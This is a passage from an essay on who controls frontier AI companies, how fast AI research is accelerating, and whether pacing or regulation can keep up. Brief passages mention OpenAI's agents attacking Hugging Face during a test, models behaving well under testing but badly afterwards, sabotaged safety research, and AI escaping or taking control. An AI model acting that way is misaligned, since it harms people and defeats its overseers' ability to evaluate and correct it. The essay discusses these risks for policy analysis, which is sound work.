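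An attack would be wrong whatever its effects, and it would probably hurt reformers too. A frightened company might restrict outside evaluators and treat critics on its staff as security risks, just when both are starting to have some influence. Politicians who oppose regulation could blame everyone who has warned about extinction, much as Bismarck punished the socialists for the actions of two gunmen who were not acting for them.

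## Who owns AI companies and who can put pressure on them

The comparison between AI reformers and social democrats is weakest on ownership. The Social Democrats did not own the factories they wanted to change, and most factory owners opposed them. They had votes, members' dues and strikes. The best-known reformers in AI founded their companies, run them and own large stakes in them, and their staff also hold shares. Bismarck responded to the socialists with social insurance as well as repression, and he did not intend to share power with them. AI executives who ask for more safety resemble him in one respect, because they also offer reforms from a position of control.

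### Reform from above

Bismarck insured workers but resisted laws to shorten hours or strengthen factory inspection, because he thought employers should decide how to run their businesses. Germany introduced a general Sunday rest and an eleven-hour limit for women in factories only in 1891, the year after he fell from power. His insurance also gave Social Democrats a foothold he had not wanted them to have. Workers paid two-thirds of the contributions to the local sickness funds and elected two-thirds of the board members, and within about twenty years Social Democrats ran many of the funds.

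Some employers ran their own welfare schemes. The Krupp steelworks in Essen built thousands of homes for its workers and paid them pensions, but it dismissed men it knew to be socialists, and anyone who left lost his pension rights.

An American case shows how long employers' promises can last. In November 1929, a few weeks after the stock market crash, President Hoover called leading industrialists to the White House, and they promised not to cut wages. Most large companies kept wage rates steady for nearly two years while their sales collapsed. Then in September 1931 U.S. Steel announced a 10 per cent cut, and other large employers quickly followed.

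If these are the better precedents, AI companies will probably adopt measures that leave their present leaders in charge, keep those measures while they can afford them, and all drop them once one major company does. Measures that become law will probably last longer. Bismarck's health insurance is still the basis of the German system, whereas few of the American employers' schemes of the 1920s survived the Depression intact.

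Reform from above also explains why Anthropic delayed its next model in November 2026 when no rule required it. The history of the Social Democratic Party does not explain this, because the party officials Michels described avoided risks to their organisation. An owner with strong convictions can make a sacrifice that a cautious official would refuse to make. But he can also change his mind, and the people who benefited cannot hold him to his decision.

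### Anthropic after its flotation

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion from the public offering and a concurrent private sale.

The investors who supplied this money got very little control. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the seven co-founders' holding company has a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, while all the ordinary shares together have 49.9 per cent. Each founder also has about 240 million ordinary shares, which together make up roughly a tenth of the company. The founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, but this will not reduce the special share's votes. That share disappears once the holding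 company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

The founders have the votes to fill three of the seven seats on Anthropic's board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust fills the other four. The trust currently has four trustees and one vacancy, and the trustees choose their own successors. Its chair, Neil Shah, works in global health, and its members include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

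The trust's majority is also less secure than it seems. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a rule for one of the trust's four seats. If the trust picks someone for that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can reject the decision and put it to an employee vote. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee. The founders already control three seats, so with the employees' support they could deny the trust a majority.

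Amodei can order a costly delay himself. Under the company's safety framework, he, as chief executive, and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the company has assessed a model's risks well enough to go ahead, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026). The board could overrule or dismiss him, and the trust could replace most of the board. But the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had seen no explicit rule requiring the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model.

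Outside shareholders can do little in either direction. Sharma writes that to enforce the trust's terms in court, they need to hold at least 10 per cent of the relevant voting shares continuously for a year and throughout the lawsuit. At November's prices, such a stake would cost about $100 billion. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Experts told ABC News (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026) that this leaves the company wide discretion over how to measure the benefit. Delaware law lets only shareholders with large enough holdings sue over how directors strike this balance, so a member of the public who fears the company's models cannot.

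The flotation therefore gave Anthropic's founders more freedom from investors. Before it, one class of investors elected its own director, according to the forum post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). A founder is now unusually free to lose money for the sake of safety, and almost as free to choose not to, unless the trust acts.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26 per cent of it and can appoint and remove every director. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. Unless the committee intervenes, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release.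 Anthropic has no committee with such a clear power to stop a release.

The law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board and may be dazzled by the potential profits. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board without a vote. These appointments help, but the committee has not yet shown that it would use its power if the chief executive objected. A critic told Fortune (2026) in June that they would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to change the 2025 agreement to make going public easier.

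OpenAI's earlier board used its strongest power on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Altman. Four days later, after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review found that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not a concern about safety. The episode still matters for safety because it showed that a board with full legal authority can lose to people who can take the company's value elsewhere.

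Google DeepMind has no comparable body. It is part of Alphabet, an ordinary company whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half the votes. DeepMind's leaders spent several years asking for more legal independence, but the talks ended in 2021 without it. Demis Hassabis can delay a model if Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, lets him. But Google's search revenue makes a delay easier for it to afford than for either rival.

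| Company | Who can order a costly delay | Who can overrule it | What outside investors can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive or board | Board, or the trust by replacing directors | Sell their shares |
| OpenAI | Chief executive or board, and the foundation's safety committee for releases | Board, or the foundation by replacing directors | Refuse new money |
| Google DeepMind | Its own head, or Alphabet's chief executive or board | Alphabet's chief executive or board, and its two founders by replacing directors | Sell their shares |

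### Governments that need investment

Formal control may matter little if whoever holds it depends on other people's money. Przeworski and the political scientist Michael Wallerstein studied how this problem affects governments in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (1988). According to the theory they tested, owners invest less when they expect to keep less, so even a government elected by workers must limit its reforms to what owners will tolerate. France's turn to austerity in 1983 is often cited as an example.

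Their model showed that the theory is partly wrong, because some taxes do not discourage investment. For an example of a tax that does, suppose an owner has $100 of profit, which she can spend now or invest to have $130 next year. She will invest only if she expects at least $120. Without a tax, she invests. If the government takes half of the $30 gain, she would end up with $115, so she spends the money instead.

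Now suppose the government takes half of whatever owners withdraw for their own spending but doesn't tax reinvested profit. If she invests the $100, she gives up only $50 of spending, and next year she can withdraw $130 and spend $65. She still gains 30 per cent, so she still invests. The tax rate cancels out because it reduces what she gives up and what she gets back by the same proportion.

This no longer holds if the owner learns of the tax in advance. If the government announces the tax today and starts collecting it next year, she can spend $100 now or $65 later, so she will take the money out before the tax starts. Przeworski and Wallerstein concluded that governments depend on capital mainly between announcing a reform and carrying it out.

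AI safety rules do not fit the theory neatly. A tax on withdrawals would hardly affect Anthropic, which Mowshowitz notes plans to pay no dividends. Pacing restricts investment directly, since training a larger model is the investment. But a government that wants slower training has no reason to fear a threat to train less. It does have reason to fear losing the other things investors might withdraw, such as construction jobs, rising share prices and a lead over China. Governments that care strongly about those things will be as cautious as the theory predicts.

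### Companies that need investors and suppliers

Sceptics of the reformers similarly argue that an AI company can stay at the frontier only if it keeps its investors and suppliers happy, whatever its charter allows. The figures for Anthropic give this argument mixed support.

Zinner puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. Mowshowitz reports that the company had $131 billion on hand before it went public, so it had nearly $250 billion afterwards. That would cover three and a half years of payments at the $70.7 billion rate, but only a little over a quarter of the total. Revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion. At that pace, a year's revenue would be slightly less than the year's commitments, and Anthropic would also have to pay its staff.

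Sharma suggests that boards should ask their finance chiefs to model a 90-day delay before every launch. Anthropic would do well in this test. Its commitments come to about $18 billion a quarter, and its cash would cover them even if a delay wiped out its revenue for three months. That is very unlikely, because customers would keep using the existing models. Neither investors nor suppliers could therefore use financial pressure to force the company to end a short pause.

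A pause of several years would be different, because Anthropic has ordered computing power assuming that the company will grow quickly. Mowshowitz interprets its plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. Even investors who cannot vote can sell their shares, which would make new shares worth less to future investors and staff.

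The suppliers are better placed to put pressure on Anthropic. Amazon owned 14.6 per cent of the company after the offering and Google 13.4 per cent, all in shares without a general vote. Google is also a direct competitor. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with equipment, has offered it loans to help pay the rent on that equipment, and bought about $1 billion of its stock. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of shares as Anthropic received and deployed its chips. AMD has paid half of that early, but Anthropic would wait longer for the rest if it slowed down. Zinner adds that these contractual rights do not show that any supplier has put pressure on Anthropic.

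OpenAI is probably more exposed to investor pressure than Google DeepMind. Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, and because it has not yet gone public, it must keep persuading private investors to pay. Google DeepMind depends on how long Alphabet is willing to divert its advertising profits. Alphabet spent about $90 billion on capital projects in 2025 and did not need outside investors' permission.

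In all three cases, finances seem to allow a delay of months but discourage one of years. In its policies and its founder's essays, Anthropic mostly attributes the limits on its caution to careless rivals and seldom mentions creditors. Judging by the figures, these explanations seem honest, at least for now.

### What staff can withhold

Employees of AI companies come closest to the Social Democrats' position, because the companies need their labour. A strike puts pressure on an employer because many workers stop at once, the employer loses money every day, and the workers can promise to come back. Dues support the workers during the strike.

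AI researchers have some advantages over coal miners. They are scarce, and the best, Karpf notes, attract offers worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. They can afford months without pay. But scarce workers can usually get what they want by bargaining individually, and if they leave, a rival will readily hire them. Their shares also give them a reason to keep quiet, since a long halt to training would probably make those shares worth less.

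Jacob Coxon, by contrast, left the industry after only four months at Anthropic. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that employees have to stay for six months before their stock vests, so he gave his up by leaving. He still had shares in OpenAI, but his warnings were unlikely to raise their value. These facts make him a credible witness. His evidence was more limited than the reaction suggested, because he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would lead it to do so later.

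Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reports that Samuel Marks, who leads a team on oversight at Anthropic, publicly supported some of Coxon's claims and wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Coxon urged other researchers to consider calling for different conditions. But a resignation puts much less pressure on a company than a strike does, because the company loses only one person, it can replace him, and he can no longer offer to return if it changes course.

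Open letters involve far more people, each of whom gives up far less. The staff who asked in July for tools to slow automated research all kept working. A letter resembles the meeting before a strike, where workers find out how many colleagues agree but have not yet stopped work. A letter can still succeed when the employer worries about recruitment and has little to lose by agreeing. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse, but in February 2025 it dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

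Unions would let staff negotiate and defend such promises, but they are weak in this industry. The Alphabet Workers Union, founded in 2021, cannot negotiate for most of its members because Google does not recognise it. American law protects strikes over pay and working conditions, but probably not strikes over which model a company trains. It also excludes managers, including some of the people with the most influence over safety.

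Whistleblowers reveal information rather than withhold their labour, so they need someone outside the company, such as a regulator or a journalist, who can act on what they reveal. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and could cancel the vested shares of those who refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance there, refused. OpenAI abandoned the practice after it became public. California's 2025 law gives whistleblowers some protection, but an employee who reports a dangerous training run still depends on someone else having the power to stop it.

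The nearest thing to a successful strike in AI was the revolt at OpenAI in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman, and they won within days. Nearly all the staff supported the revolt, Microsoft had offered them jobs, and they had a financial motive because the crisis had put a planned sale of their shares in doubt. A revolt in favour of a costly safety measure would have such broad support only if most staff cared enough about the measure, and it would lack the financial motive.

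Automated research weakens all these forms of pressure, though perhaps not steadily. If AI systems could do nine of the ten tasks involved in improving a model and people had to do the tenth, a walkout would still stop the work. That would change once the systems could do the tenth task, so the staff may seem as powerful as ever until shortly before they lose their power. In practice the systems would do the last task badly at first, and a company facing a strike might accept slower progress. Companies would also employ fewer people who could notice wrongdoing and report it.

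When shipping companies began to mechanise cargo handling, dockworkers on the American west coast bargained while they could still close the ports. In 1960, their union accepted the new methods in return for a $29 million fund for guaranteed earnings and early retirement. AI researchers could likewise use their present scarcity to win lasting concessions, such as giving an outside body the power to stop a training run. However, the dockworkers were bargaining for their own incomes, and people are easier to keep united over their pay than over a risk to everyone.

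### Should a company head set the pace?

Karpf argues that the head of a company should not decide how society responds to the danger. He says that money and regulation shape new technologies, and that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and would change as soon as they got in its way. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could already hold AI companies responsible for the harm their products cause, which would mean a government need not wait for a company to design the rules.

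He also relays the blogger SE Gyges's criticism of METR, one of the groups Amodei suggested as an embedded evaluator. Gyges considers METR too small and too close to the industry, and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Even a law requiring evaluators would solve only part of this problem, because the field is so small that inspectors often know the people they inspect.

Amodei's later conduct counts against some of these charges. The law he proposed in November would let outside testers block Anthropic's models too. Mowshowitz had concluded from the company's October filing that it would do nothing alone to pace itself except admit evaluators. A month later it delayed its next model without waiting for its rivals, so this time the plan became stricter. A defender could add that waiting for a well-designed law means accepting no restraint until one passes.

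These replies do not answer the central objection, which is that Amodei chose the length of the delay and what would count as success, and the people at risk had no part in either decision. The same would be true of a much longer delay. Reform from above usually has this weakness, and the example of Hoover's industrialists shows that it can arise even when reformers act in good faith.

Isabelle Ferreras, a sociologist at the University of Louvain, would give staff a share in the decision. In *Ethical and Safe AI Development* (Ferreras, 2025), she argues that AI changes too quickly for outside regulators, who either stifle useful work or end up serving the companies. Workers know about the risks first, but she thinks whistleblower protection is too weak for them to share what they know, partly because companies can offer departing staff generous payments in exchange for silence.

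She proposes giving each company two chambers, like a parliament. Shareholders would elect one and workers the other. The chambers would jointly choose the top managers, and either could veto a major strategic decision. She compares the present arrangement to a Britain governed by the House of Lords alone. The plan goes further than German codetermination, which usually leaves shareholders the deciding vote.

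Workers' votes would not necessarily slow a company down. *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by the economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, compared German companies formed before and after a 1994 law ended compulsory worker seats on the boards of some new firms. It found that companies with worker directors invested no less than the others, and possibly more. This should reassure people who fear that worker representation would ruin a company, though it is less encouraging for those who hope it would restrain one.

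Ferreras's division between capital and labour is also blurred in AI companies, where staff are shareholders. OpenAI's employees used their collective power to restore a chief executive and protect a share sale. A workers' chamber could veto a pause as easily as a reckless launch. Ferreras could reply that staff would vote differently if they had a regular say and did not have to choose between their chief executive and the collapse of the company. The July letter and Marks's remark about senior employees suggest that many would. Including contractors, such as data labellers, would add voters with fewer shares. But she wrote before companies had automated much of their research, and a workers' chamber loses its claim to special knowledge as fewer workers understand the models.

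Anthropic's rule about the contested board seat could be a small test of her idea. If the nominating committee ever rejects the trust's choice, the employees will have to decide between the founders and the trust meant to restrain them.

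## Speed and mistakes that cannot be undone

A workers' chamber or a licensing law would probably take years to set up, and AI companies would keep improving their models in the meantime. The German Social Democrats were able to wait for their reforms. They put the eight-hour day in their programme in October 1891 and won it by decree in November 1918, 27 years later and after a revolution. Workers lost a great deal of health and leisure during the delay, but the reform was as useful in 1918 as it would have been in 1891, because a limit on hours does not go out of date when employers buy better machines.

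### Legislators and laboratories

Legislators now work faster. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and companies' duties for general-purpose models began 52 months later, in August 2025. The Commission's draft had no rules for such models, so legislators added them during the negotiations. California's SB 53 took 12 months from its introduction in January 2025 to its first binding duties, or 23 months counting from the introduction of SB 1047, the bill it replaced. Companies can change their own rules faster still. In September 2026, Amodei promised embedded evaluators, and Anthropic was working with them by November.

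The evaluation group METR measures AI progress by time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the time human experts need for tasks that an AI agent is expected to complete at a given success rate, such as 50%. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the horizon doubled every four months in METR's original chart, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. In the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

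Research efficiency has grown even faster. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested AI models and 24 human experts on eight open-ended AI research problems, with at least two experts on each. The models and experts chose experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments on a single chip. A model that needs 20 hours of computing to match what the best expert achieved in 40 gets a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 got 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results, regardless of the computing used, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

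The table shows how many doublings would fit into the time each kind of reform took. It is an illustration, not a forecast.

| Reform | Period | Months | Doublings at 3 months each | Doublings at 14.6 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-hour day in Germany | October 1891 to November 1918 | 325 | 108 | 22 |
| EU AI Act | April 2021 to August 2025 | 52 | 17 | 3.6 |
| SB 53 | January 2025 to January 2026 | 12 | 4 | 0.8 |
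| A company's change to its own policy | Any three months | 3 | 1 | 0.2 |

Seventeen doublings would make a model about 130,000 times as efficient, and few trends of this kind last that long. Doublings also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under different assumptions, but the horizons themselves could be 2.3 times too long or too short.

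A more serious objection is that benchmarks may be a poor guide to ordinary research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their own internal work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolation gave a horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam had no comparable data from Anthropic, which may be further ahead, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone.

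The mismatch remains even on the slowest of these measures. At one doubling every 14.6 months, models' results would improve about twelvefold in the 52 months the AI Act took. A law that lists dangerous abilities could easily be out of date before it applied.

### Why gradual reform needs falling risk

Slow lawmaking would matter less if AI were becoming safer anyway. If the chance of an irreversible disaster is *p*₁ in the first year, *p*₂ in the second, and so on, the chance of avoiding one for *n* years is (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*). For illustration, *p*₁ is 2 per cent, a figure chosen only to make the arithmetic easy.

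- If the risk halves every year, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 96 per cent.
- If it stays at 2 per cent, the chance of surviving 20 years is about 67 per cent, and it keeps falling towards zero after that.
- If it doubles every year, the chance of surviving five years is about 49 per cent. One more year reduces it to 18 per cent.

Survival is likely in the first case because all the future risks add up to only 4 per cent. Gradualists need the total risk to be similarly limited. Better safeguards in each year's model are not enough if its greater abilities still make it more dangerous overall than the last.

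The calculation is compatible with Amodei's view that the danger depends on how people build AI, because companies and governments can change the yearly risk. Gradual reform is then a bet that they can reduce the risk faster than new capabilities increase it.

The calculation also treats the risk as known, which slightly understates the chance of survival in the constant case. Suppose the annual risk is equally likely to be zero or 4 per cent. The risk in the first year still averages 2 per cent, but the chance of surviving 20 years rises from 67 to 72 per cent, because each safe year makes it more likely that the risk is zero. But a safe year with weak models is poor evidence that much stronger ones are safe.

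### Defeats that leave no second attempt

The Social Democrats could recover from most of their defeats. In the 1907 election they fell from 81 seats in the Reichstag to 43, and five years later they won 110. They could recover because the party, its voters and the country still existed. If an AI system killed everyone or permanently took control away from people, nobody could try again with a better policy.

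Supporters of a halt or takeover often cite this asymmetry as a reason to act now, but a botched break can be irreversible too. After the Bolsheviks closed the Constituent Assembly in January 1918, Russians had no competitive national election for more than seventy years. A government that seized advanced AI might be even harder to remove. A halt could also go wrong if only the more careful countries observed it. If it stopped training but let companies keep collecting chips, capability might jump suddenly when training resumed, leaving companies with no experience of the models in between. Bombing a data centre to enforce a ban could start a war between nuclear powers.

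The same calculation should include these dangers. Suppose a rupture has a 10 per cent chance of irreversible failure and removes all further risk if it succeeds. The chance of survival is then 90 per cent, which is lower than under gradual reform that halves the risk every year, but much higher than under 20 years of a constant 2 per cent annual risk. A rupture is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who expects the risk to double, but not for someone who thinks reforms are already reducing it quickly.

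### Is AI research about to accelerate?

Whether the risk rises or falls depends largely on recursive self-improvement. The most important recent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying the company's data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

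The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Outsiders have to trust METR's reading of this evidence, and METR thought much of it had several plausible interpretations.

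Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling the pace of AI progress would take much more than twice the effective research labour. Capabilities improve because companies use more computing and researchers find better algorithms. If the two used to contribute equally and computing keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total pace to double. Researchers also need computing to test their ideas. If labour and computing matter equally in those tests, tripling the pace of discovery takes nine times as much effective labour. The easy ideas also run out sooner, so Cotra settles on a roughly tenfold speed-up for researchers, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report.

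The labour required depends heavily on how much progress has sped up. On the same assumptions, progress at 1.4 times the old pace would require about three times as much labour, and progress at 1.1 times the old pace would require less than 1.5 times as much. METR's range therefore covers anything from a modest improvement in tools to a complete change in how AI research works.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives some independent support for a speed-up. In this small experiment, researchers randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, which makes them about 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot study, and it tested only one task, which had a clear measure of success.

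Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project changed their forecast after METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean a system that a company would rather keep than the world's best human researchers. Three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model put the chance of a speed-up as large as the one they infer from METR's report at less than 4 per cent. They take this as a reason to expect faster progress, but it also shows that their model was wrong somewhere, and they could not firmly establish where.

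### The case that institutions set the pace

Other researchers expect people and organisations to slow AI's effects. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest effects to take decades, because inventing a method, turning it into a product and persuading people to adopt it are separate steps, each with its own speed limit. They also warn that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

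In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take self-improvement seriously but doubt most tests for it. Companies can quickly train AI on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between these tasks and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the results.

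Other tests showed the same gap. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick, easily checked results, so their three-month doubling may not apply to research whose results are slow or hard to check.

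The argument about institutions works better for some dangers than for others. Clinical trials will delay the benefits of a drug that AI discovers, and slow adoption will give many workers time to adjust. But a company can use a new model in its own research as soon as it finishes training, without waiting for customers or regulators. Slow adoption also offers little protection against accidents like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Kapoor and colleagues could reply that they also want to make society more resilient, which would limit the damage from an escaped system.

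### What would settle the dispute

Socialists argued for decades about whether capitalism would collapse, as Luxemburg expected and Bernstein did not. The argument was hard to settle partly because nobody had set a date, so believers could cite each slump as evidence and sceptics could cite each recovery. Lifland and colleagues have at least given a year, so their forecast can be shown to be wrong.

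However, a successful slowdown would prevent a clear test of the prediction. Luxemburg hoped to make use of the collapse of capitalism, whereas the AI Futures Project wants to prevent the acceleration it predicts. If companies slow down and no superhuman AI researcher appears in 2027, both sides can say they were right.

Better evidence could come sooner. The case for self-improvement would be much stronger if Anthropic's pace kept rising while its computing power grew at a steady rate, and if expert reviewers began to accept papers by AI agents without knowing who wrote them. METR's staff could also repeat their test and see whether they would use any of the evaluations that AI designs. The case for institutions would be stronger if scores on checkable tasks kept rising fast while overall progress slowed towards its old rate, which would suggest that human judgement had become the bottleneck.

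Companies hold most of the data needed for these tests. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. It includes a first snapshot of Anthropic's figures, which the company plans to let its embedded evaluators monitor.

### How much time a slowdown gains

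Some delays gain much more time than others. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, about a twentieth of the postponement. The gain is small because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate slightly underestimates the delay.

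Waiting before using a new model for capabilities research would do more than delaying a training run. If companies observed Anthropic's 14-day wait throughout the coming acceleration, Lifland expects that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. He expects the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for the law to delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. They also come from forecasters whose model did not predict the recent acceleration, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The ranking of the measures is more believable, because a wait affects how AI speeds up its own development, while delaying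 a training run mostly does not.

Amodei and Lifland disagree much more about how much time is needed. Amodei has high hopes for an extra year or two, whereas Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China proved determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the race.

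A delay is valuable only if people use it to make AI safer. In the earlier example, the yearly risk starts at 2 per cent and doubles each year. If a year's delay carried no risk but achieved nothing, the chance of surviving the five years after it would still be 49 per cent. If researchers used the delay to halve the risk in every later year, that chance would rise to 72 per cent. A short delay with a clear research plan could therefore reduce the risk more than a long delay without one.

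### Using AI to speed up safety research

AI might also do some of the safety work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September the company had an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI is aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028 and hopes it will also work on alignment and defences against dangerous AI. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI also says it should not necessarily pursue rapid self-improvement.

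Using AI for safety research could help, but only if it speeds up that research enough relative to capabilities research. Suppose that at the old pace, dangerous capabilities and adequate safeguards were both two years away. If AI makes capabilities research twice as fast and safety research one and a half times as fast, the dangerous capabilities would arrive in 12 months and the safeguards in 16, leaving a four-month gap even though safety research had sped up.

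There is some reason to expect such a gap. AI is best at research with results that are easy to check, and it is often hard to check whether a model is safe, especially if it can behave well during a test and badly afterwards. The evaluations that METR's staff found useless were also a kind of safety work. But Jaffe and Sherburn's problems included making models resist hostile prompts, so at least some safety work can be measured and automated.

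Pacing could favour safety by giving safety researchers a head start with each new model, as Anthropic's 14-day wait does, and a longer wait would extend that head start. The plan is still risky if the new model is untrustworthy, because the model might do poor safety research that its supervisors cannot recognise as poor.

### Building powers before anyone needs them

Governments could also prepare powers now and decide later whether to use them. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock assume that transformative AI may arrive within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and that nobody yet knows how best to govern it. They expect AI to need some regulation eventually, and think a government that waits for certainty may run out of time to build the institutions it needs. They reject leaving safety to the market, because companies do not bear all the harm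 a disaster causes, but they think strict precautionary rules could drive development abroad and stifle useful work.

Winter and Bullock's proposals include reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, secure information sharing between allied governments, and better security for AI models. Governments would also build the capacity to test models before release, and regulators could update legal definitions without a new statute. Winter and Bullock argue that these measures would cost taxpayers money but place only negligible burdens on companies.

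The proposal would have legislatures do the slowest part of lawmaking in advance. An agency that already exists and has authority might respond to a new danger in weeks, about as fast as a company changes its own policy. *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter signed by 1,386 AI company employees, similarly asks for an "option to buy time", and a comment published with the letter calls for building the tools for pacing "before we need them".

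But legislators still have to pass the first law, which could take as long as passing any other. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, a new agency might still be hiring staff when the danger arrives. The plan also works only if the agency can stop a training run. Reporting requirements alone would let officials watch an emergency develop without the power to intervene, and compulsory testing with a power to block would be more than a negligible burden. Winter and Bullock's low estimate of the cost to companies therefore fits the weaker version of their plan better than the version that would help in a crisis.

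Officials would also have to decide when to use the power. The evidence will probably be disputed and partly secret, as it was in METR's assessment, and companies with valuable models will argue that officials should wait. A law could reduce this problem by naming a trigger in advance, such as a measured doubling in the pace of progress, and requiring a temporary stop unless the agency publicly explains why it isn't needed.

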